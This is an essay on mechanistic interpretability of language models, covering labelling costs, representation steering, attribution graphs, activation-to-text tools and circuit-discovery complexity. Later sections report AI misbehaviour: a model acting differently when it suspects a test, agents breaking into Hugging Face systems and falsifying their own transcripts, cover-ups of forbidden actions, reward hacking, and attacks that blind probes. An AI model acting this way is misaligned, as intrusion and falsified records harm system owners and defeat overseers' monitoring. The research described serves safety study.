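A dictionary of 34 million features is of little use until a person or a model works out what the features mean. In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Given samples of text with a neuron's activations, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

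Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Labelling every neuron had become fairly easy, but most of the labels were poor, partly because a short phrase cannot describe the several unrelated meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

The price of a label then fell quickly. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million dictionary features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The cost per feature had fallen in about a year from 13 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, roughly as large a drop as in the price of a mapped neuron between the worm and the zebrafish. Like a neuron in a connectome, though, a labelled feature is only an entry in a list of parts, and its label does not show how the model computes or uses it.

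Training the dictionaries became the more resource-intensive step. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. It covered the versions with up to 9 billion parameters most fully. The project used over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 petabytes of activations, ten times the volume of the MICrONS images.

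Nobody had built a complete dictionary of a large model's features. Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features with its current methods would take far more compute than training the model. OpenAI thought that the largest models might need billions or trillions of features. These estimates deserve the same caution as Wellcome's cost estimate for mapping a mouse brain, and for the same reason.

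### Finding a direction and adding it

In October 2023, the same month as Bricken's paper, Zou and colleagues argued against studying networks through their individual neurons and circuits. They cited the Hopfieldian view of the brain and doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, since some networks keep working after a researcher removes entire layers. But that may only show that circuits have backups, which would make them harder to find without making them unimportant.

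Their method begins with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For honesty, they told the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other, and recorded its activations for each. They then looked for a direction that separates the two. Suppose a model has three units and gives these activations:

| | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 4) | (4, 0, −3) |
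| Pair 2 | (6, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 5) | (4, 0, −3) |

The difference has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.8, 0, −0.6), which Zou's team called a reading vector. Real differences don't match this neatly, so the team usually took their first principal component.

To read honesty from a new set of activations, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in v and adds the results. The activations (1, 7, 3) give 0.8 + 0 − 1.8 = −1, on the dishonest side. To change the model's behaviour, she adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running. Adding 5v turns (1, 7, 3) into (5, 7, 0), which scores 4. The second unit has the highest activation, but it does not affect the score because it did not differ between the prompts.

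Zou's team tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. Adding a reading vector for honesty raised this to 42.4%. A stronger variant recalculated the direction for every input and reached 54.0%, but needed more than three times as much computation per answer. Telling the model to be more truthful did not help.

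The method needed at most 128 examples to find a direction, and sometimes only five. The months spent on Chinchilla produced no comparable improvement in behaviour. As with the brain-computer interface for speech, a population-level method gave useful results without anyone tracing a connection. This supports the fourth premise of the cost argument.

Reading without steering was less impressive. With the same model, Zou's team used directions from three sets of examples to choose TruthfulQA answers, and chose correctly 49.6% to 54.2% of the time. Asking the model how truthful each answer was gave 50.3%. The directions had a clearer advantage in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 65.9% to 69.8% compared with 59.2% for asking.

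### What the direction leaves unexplained

Someone has to choose the concept before the search begins, then write prompts that vary it and little else. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still describes contrasting pairs of inputs as the starting point. The method needs few labels. Zou's team mostly found the direction without any, but used a small labelled set to choose which layer to read and which end of the direction meant "true". With so few examples, the analysis sometimes picked up a superficial difference between the prompts instead of the concept, and accuracy then fell well below average.

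A direction can also predict a concept without affecting what the model does, like A minus B in the toy circuit with two light sensors. Zou's team compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, or how desirable a situation is. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, predicted utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the model's output. The team therefore recommends further tests, such as removing a direction to see whether performance drops, then restoring it to see whether performance recovers.

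A direction that passes those tests may still not represent what its name suggests. The team's indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, so it may have been tracking violent language more than intent. A direction also does not show how the model estimates what is true, which components produce that estimate, or what else changes when someone adds the direction.

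By 2024 both approaches were using directions in the space of activations. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is such a direction, and researchers can strengthen it much as Zou's team strengthened honesty. In May 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations on almost any subject. Zou's method took little compute to find a direction for a concept someone had already named, while training a dictionary took far more but could turn up features that nobody had thought to look for.

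## Laboratories revise their aims, 2025 to December 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic published its most detailed maps so far of the computations inside a commercial model, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope. By December 2026 both laboratories had set aside the goal of complete maps, as other researchers were finding reasons to be more hopeful about them.

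### A wiring diagram for one prompt

The dictionaries of 2024 listed a model's features without showing how one leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced those links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using diagrams called attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt.

To draw one, the team needs parts whose interactions are easy to calculate. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features. They then run the prompt through a copy of the model in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs, correcting the copy's errors at each layer so that it matches the original. They also freeze how much weight each attention head gives each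 word. Each feature's effect on a later one is then its activation times the strength of the connection between them.

One of the team's prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature promoting the answer "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for naming capitals contributes another 2, and the correction contributes 1. The "Austin" feature's total is 5, and the graph accounts for four fifths of it. The team calculates these contributions for every active feature, discards the features with little influence on the answer, groups the rest by meaning, and tests the result in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

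This is close to what Chalfie's team achieved with the worm's touch reflex. A person can follow the chain of steps, and it still holds when someone intervenes. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only part of the computation. Because they had frozen the attention heads, the graphs did not show why a head attended to particular tokens. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

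If "a few hours" means three and one prompt in four yields a satisfying account, each such account takes about 12 hours, and one person could produce around 170 a year. The people who traced the worm's nervous system could stop at 302 neurons, but nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive, so it is hard to say what would count as finishing. The hours per prompt should fall, however. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists among the field's successes that AI agents can now carry out some investigations themselves.

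### Simple probes beat the dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful job better than existing tools. They chose detecting harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which works like one of Zou's reading vectors except that researchers fit its weights to labelled examples. The DeepMind team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but only asked for the text in capital letters.

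The team expected the dictionaries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A classifier using a single dictionary feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

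The team also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves, and that probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

The dictionaries helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such problems with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and gave them a lower priority without abandoning them. Their main concern was that the method produced too little for the effort researchers put into it. They also doubted that anyone could fix all its flaws, and thought it might never transform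 the field, although they admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

### The case against complete maps

In a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called for moving money from mechanistic interpretability to top-down work. They argued in part that a large model's weights can fill a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of that information. They also cited DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as one more disappointment in a long series.

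Their argument is also mainly about cost. The point about compression is a good objection to a complete account that fits in someone's head, and Lillicrap and Kording had said something similar about networks that play Go. It is a weaker objection to partial accounts like the Dallas graph, which leave out nearly all of the terabyte, as a direction for honesty also does.

DeepMind's team went further in December 2025 and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, that September, summarised Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". Under the new "pragmatic" programme, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), find a measurable task on current models that can stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The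 team aims to limit exploration without such a task to two weeks.

Several of Google DeepMind's reasons are about difficulty. Ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress. Dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers remove a component from a model, later components compensate, which makes it harder to learn what the removed component does. Other reasons are about urgency. The team puts substantial probability on AGI within two to five years and wants its work to be useful within about ten. It would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks researchers fool themselves without such feedback.

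The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios, but it wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80 of them. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, some of them just by contrasting scenarios labelled fictional with scenarios labelled real. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that steering the model away from these directions brought misaligned actions back at rates of up to 8 or 9%, although most settings gave 5% or less. Steering along random directions had no such effect. DeepMind points out that sparse autoencoders, despite the effort put into developing them, did no better than these simple directions.

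The researchers learned that the original score was misleading, but not how the model recognises a test. Even at its worst, the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

Some critics of the pragmatic programme replied that Newton and Darwin could not have named the payoff of their work in advance. The worm's connectome would have failed a two-week limit, since Thomson's first pictures were useless and the map appeared 17 years after White joined the group. But Brenner's group had time to wait, and a laboratory that expects AGI within five years may not.

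Anthropic changed its aims more gradually. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long worked towards fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction.

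Most of the reasons in the update concern urgency. Developers watch for misbehaviour mainly by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed explaining. Lindsey also cites the effort involved, since a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce.

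Because the laboratories cite urgency, their two announcements are stronger evidence about what they need than about what bottom-up research could eventually achieve. Even a complete map that was certain to explain everything would be a poor choice for a team that needs answers in 18 months. DeepMind says explicitly that it cannot rule out bottom-up research succeeding with more time and investment.

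### The return to neurons

The strongest challenge to this pessimism came from Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had studied the curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the autumn of 2026, argued that researchers had abandoned individual neurons by mistake.

In 2023 the evidence had looked bad for neurons. When Bricken's team scored neurons in their one-layer model for how well a person could understand them, the median score was 0 out of 14. By its most generous measure, OpenAI's project to label GPT-2's neurons found 1.7% of them interpretable. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, are very different:

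| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2 to 4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in recent language models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things.

Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings. In 2019 he and Olah had found a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread across dog neurons. When he re-examined it, he found that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

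Cammarata's retraining experiments are more persuasive. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, we would expect the small versions to have many neurons that respond to unrelated things.

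He thinks many of the remaining oddities come from neurons that branch into new meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that its meanings were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what she counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as a precise score. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But Henry notes that the essay's one graph from a model of that size shows a hand-picked slice, and that Goodfire has not yet begun full audits at that scale. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that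 Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Researchers outside Goodfire reached a similar view of neurons. Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running activations. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1, for example, fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less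 of sampled cases.

They also addressed the objection that models spread facts over too many neurons for anyone to trace. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact because most of those neurons represented related concepts.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered about as well as methods that require training. They detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

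The detection result agrees with DeepMind's. A trained probe is the better tool if a researcher already knows what she is looking for and has examples of it. A model's neurons need no extra training, whereas dictionaries like Gemma Scope's take a great deal of compute to train. If neurons are nearly as readable as dictionary features, much of the expense of the bottom-up approach since 2023 was avoidable. That would weaken the first premise of the cost argument as it applies to AI.

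### Named parts and unexplained behaviour

Every neuron in the worm had a name and a class by 1986, but almost four decades later Emmons wrote that the functions of many were still unknown. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has a similar view of language models. It thinks labelled neurons and sparse circuits (those with only a few important parts) did not explain complex behaviours.

The comparison with the worm is only partly fair, because White's names described a neuron's shape and connections, while Goodfire's labels describe when a neuron is active, which worm biologists could not measure across the whole brain until recently. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are predictable as well as easy to describe. By the standards set out at the start, the researchers have a list of labelled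 parts and some ability to predict what each part will do, but this does not explain how the parts together produce, say, a decision to cheat on a test.

In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a related doubt about where the predictions hold. The writer asked which texts Goodfire had used, because the field's original purpose was to anticipate dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes testing whether an explanation helps you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does.

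Goodfire reported that in models that use only some of their neurons for each word, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the average prediction error by 2.9%. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or that the error nearly quadrupled on 1% of the text and did not change on the rest. Anyone concerned about rare, dangerous behaviour would need to know which of these happened.

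The worm's history suggests that researchers could make progress by picking one narrow behaviour, as Chalfie's team did with the touch reflex, and switching off the labelled artificial neurons that might cause it. This would be much faster than destroying a worm's neurons with a laser. Connections seem useful here too. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel and colleagues report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour, which Zou's team could find out only by testing.

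It is also early to call the new work a disappointment, because Cammarata's critics have had a few weeks of results to judge it by, compared with four decades for critics of the worm's map.

### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoder probably changed daily practice at Anthropic more than any other tool. It turns a list of activations directly into a written description, without analysing neurons or circuits. Earlier methods trained models to answer questions about activations, and *LatentQA* presented one such method as a more expressive probe for top-down work. But those earlier methods needed training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right description of an activation.

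Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got round this with two modified copies of the model. One reads an activation, h, and writes a description, z. The other reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training makes the following as small as possible:

error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy cannot rebuild the activation, so the first copy learns to include it. The team starts both copies with ordinary text summaries, which alone explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. After training, the descriptions explain 60 to 80%.

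The formula doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. The two copies could have developed a private code, for instance one in which the order of the paragraphs carried information. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the plain meaning of the words.

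The descriptions are also somewhat connected to the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the first line included a plan to use "rabbit". The team edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model in the corresponding direction. The model then used "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

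In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed that the model repeatedly represented the user as a non-native English speaker, so the team looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and found some.

The best evidence that the method adds something comes from an auditing game in which AI agents investigated a model without seeing its training data. Anthropic had trained the model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agents usually failed to find the motive even with the method, but they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

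Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training does not reduce it. For example, a description might name a particular Korean chronicle when the text only concerns Korean history. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for the claims they most want, which are about the model's reasoning.

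The team therefore checks the descriptions against other evidence. In one test, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the calculator's. In this case the team got its hypothesis from a population-level tool and tested it with a more laborious bottom-up one.

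*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, argues that such tools fail by both of the field's standards. They do not provide a mechanism, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and they may invent the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to catch. The objection about mechanism is fair, but whether the one about monitoring holds depends on how people use the descriptions.

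### Reading models while they work

Anthropic first used the tool to check whether its models knew they were being tested. The team took 50 random words from each of a model's transcripts and counted the transcript if the description of any of them mentioned a test. They counted 26% of transcripts on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they counted 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

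A rule like this could easily produce false alarms, because each transcript has 50 chances to trigger one. An error rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, so its error rate on those conversations must be below about 0.02%. Benchmark problems look more like tests, so the tool may make more mistakes on them. The team also rewrote some tests to be more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell, as it should have.

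Using the tool on every activation would take a lot of computation. It generates hundreds of tokens per activation, so at 300 tokens each, a 10,000-token transcript with one activation per token would require 3 million. In May 2026 Anthropic called the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, some of Anthropic's production monitors were based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

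Linear probes require far fewer resources, and Smith and colleagues had already recommended them for monitoring. Goodfire uses them too, despite its enthusiasm for neurons. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. But Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers made a probe miss all its targets, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

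The alternative is to trust what models write, and an incident in July 2026 showed the risk. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, who relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own records and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined its activations.

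## Where brains and artificial networks differ as things to map

The third premise of the cost argument is that artificial networks share the features of nervous systems that made the biological maps costly and hard to interpret. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal to trace every neuron in a network, gave reasons to doubt this in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He listed the advantages that make his job easier than a neuroscientist's and urged AI researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible".

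### What developers already have

The most obvious advantage of an artificial network is that its developer already has every connection in a file, with its sign and exact strength. Biologists paid about $5 million to map the worm's connections and spent decades of labour on the fly's, and neither map includes the strength of the connections.

A researcher studying an artificial network can record every unit at once, on as many inputs as she likes. The recordings have no noise, and the units are unchanged when she returns the next day. By contrast, Randi's team needed 113 worms and seven years to cover two thirds of the neuron pairs in the worm's head. The MICrONS team had to match glowing cells to cells in the micrographs by hand. An artificial network doesn't require this step because the recordings and the wiring come from the same file.

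Interventions are also much easier in artificial networks. Chalfie's team killed cells with a laser and could not bring them back, but an AI researcher can set a unit to zero, restore it, or change a single weight. AI researchers can also all study identical copies of the same network, whereas the 1986 worm diagram joined parts of several animals, and Haspel's plan would pool data from thousands of worms that may differ. Olah wrote that he and his collaborators all knew a particular unit of InceptionV1 as a car detector, so each could build on what the others had found.

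Olah's other two advantages apply mainly to image networks. These networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in their early layers 10,000-fold. He counted about 1,000 in InceptionV1's early vision, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also adjust random noise until it becomes an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron, which helps separate what the neuron detects from what tends to appear alongside it. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, but Olah pointed out that the image may then contain things only the stand-in responds to. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but a large one still has over a million distinct neurons.

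Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he said language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged an audience that mostly wanted to understand animals. If language models are easier to study, failing to understand a worm's nervous system is only weak evidence that people will fail to understand a model.

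But these advantages mostly concern access. Jonas and Kording also had every connection, every state and a perfect simulator for the 6502 chip, and the standard methods still did not reveal how the chip worked. The weights of GPT-2 have been public since 2019, but nobody has read them and explained how the model writes. Developers keep the weights of most commercial models private, so outsiders don't even have that access.

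### What a connectome may teach that weights do not

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit that launched E11 Bio, has argued that a brain's wiring could reveal its architecture and learning rules. AI developers already know both for their own networks, because they choose the number of layers, what connects to what and how training changes the weights before training begins. Nobody has an equivalent description of a brain, so biologists may learn more from a connectome than AI researchers learn from a table of weights.

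He may have in mind cases like the fly's mushroom body, where the map shows part of a learning rule. It shows which outputs each dopamine neuron can reach, and therefore where a reward or punishment could change a connection.

If Marblestone is right, the worm connectome's record may overstate how much people would learn from a map of an artificial network, since the developer already knows much of what a connectome is good at revealing. The developer doesn't know what training put into the weights. A fly likewise stores what it has learned, for example about a smell, largely in the strengths of its connections, which connectomes do not measure directly. Biologists have therefore had little chance to find out whether people can read learned content from a complete set of connection strengths.

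Biologists also have clues that AI researchers lack, because a neuron has a shape, a position, a transmitter and often a recognisable type. The units in an MLP layer differ only in their weights, and swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Artificial networks are also wired less selectively. A worm neuron has about 25 synapses, while a unit in a language model can influence every unit in every later layer.

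### Pricing the labels for one model

The cost of a complete map has three parts: acquiring the wiring, labelling the parts, and explaining how they produce behaviour. Most cost estimates in connectomics, from the worm's $16,500 per neuron to the billions projected for a mouse, are for acquiring the wiring. The developer of an artificial network has the wiring at no extra cost.

To see what labelling might cost, take Qwen3-32B, the model whose neurons Cammarata audited. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 64 layers, and *Qwen3 58B Embiggened*, the documentation for an enlarged version of the model, shows that each layer of the original has 25,600 MLP units. To count a model's neurons, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the two numbers:

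64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

This is about ten times the number of neurons in the male fly's brain and nerve cord, and the count excludes attention heads. Labelling them all at one hour per neuron would take 819 person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. At the $120,000 per person-year assumed for the worm, that would cost $98 million.

The one-hour figure is a guess, and software is far cheaper. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, for about 4.6 cents each. They built on OpenAI's method for GPT-2, but generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on other texts. For one neuron, a vague description about technical terms scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

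The table applies several rates to Qwen3-32B, including the one that EleutherAI estimated for dictionary features.

| Way of labelling | Per neuron | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, as thoroughly as the curve detectors (about 100 hours) | $6,000 | $9.8 billion, or 82,000 person-years |
| By hand, one hour each | $60 | $98 million, or 819 person-years |
| Choi and colleagues | 4.6 cents | $75,000 |
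| EleutherAI, with an openly available model | 0.09 cents | $1,400 |

Labelling one mid-sized language model to the most thorough standard would take almost as much labour as Wellcome estimated in 2023 for proofreading a mouse brain, while labelling it to the cheapest standard would cost less than a laptop. The cost also depends on which model writes the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimated that describing every feature in one GPT-2 dictionary would cost $65 with a small OpenAI model and $1,088 with a larger one.

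The cheap automatic descriptions are not obviously worse than ones people write quickly. Choi's team also described some neurons by hand, and the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. The score is a correlation between predicted and actual activity, so the automatic descriptions account for about 37% of the variation in activity. Most of the test texts activated the neuron strongly, and Choi and colleagues note that a behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activity, which their descriptions might not cover.

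### Why labels do not add up to an explanation

Some labels explain very little. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the parts of models, gives one dictionary feature from Qwen3-32B the machine-written label "take to describing action". A label can also accurately describe when a feature is active without explaining what the feature does. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. It made more sense once the labelling model's input also included the words the feature promoted, which were "she", "her" and related pronouns.

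Even a perfect set of labels would not show how the neurons work together. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, 10,240 for its input and 5,120 for what it adds to the model's running activations. The model has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and the earlier neuron in each pair can affect the later one. At 4.6 cents per pair, describing them all would cost about $61 billion. Most of these pairs probably matter very little, but someone still has to find out which ones matter, on which inputs and in what combinations, and neither $98 million nor $75,000 pays for that work.

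### When finding a circuit is intractable

Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all the others are silent. The worm's 302 neurons form about 10⁹¹ possible sets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't prove the problem is hard, because there may be a way to solve it without checking every set, just as a navigation app can find the shortest route without checking every route.

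Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked whether a similar shortcut exists for neural circuits and found that no method works efficiently for every possible circuit unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one, which most computer scientists doubt. A method is efficient here if the number of experiments it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of neurons. Ramaswamy describes the growth as exponential, but ruling out all slower growth would take a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

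The result applies even if the researcher has the connectome, or an exact simulation she can manipulate freely. Anyone with a model's weights has such a simulation, so the advantages Olah describes do not remove the barrier.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for artificial networks made of MLP layers. In the worst case, it is intractable to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network on even one input. Requiring the circuit to match on every input makes the problem harder. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small does not help in general, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

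A computer can answer other questions quickly. It can find the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, which is close to what labelling requires. It can also find a circuit that works on a given input and has at least one part known to be essential, although the circuit may contain many unnecessary parts. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why a popular method that removes one component at a time sometimes gives interesting results.

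An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how that method can go wrong. A network has two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- Part 1 outputs y.
- Parts 2 and 3 each output x.
- Parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if x and y differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the final output always equals y.

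Part 1 can produce the right output alone. But a researcher who removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the output stays right, will be able to remove only part 6. Removing part 2, for instance, makes the output wrong because nothing is left to cancel part 3. The five remaining parts therefore all seem essential. Parts 2 and 4 also produce the right output together, though neither can alone, so there are at least two correct explanations that share no parts.

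Degeneracy therefore affects the search for circuits as well as their parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether such explanations are unique, trained small networks to act as logic gates and counted the circuits and interpretations that fit them. The number of possible interpretations of a single circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size.

### Why real networks may be easier

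These worst-case proofs show that no efficient method works on every network, but they don't show that a trained language model is one of the hard cases. Adolfi's proofs also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, but a researcher may accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting approximate outputs would make the search easier.

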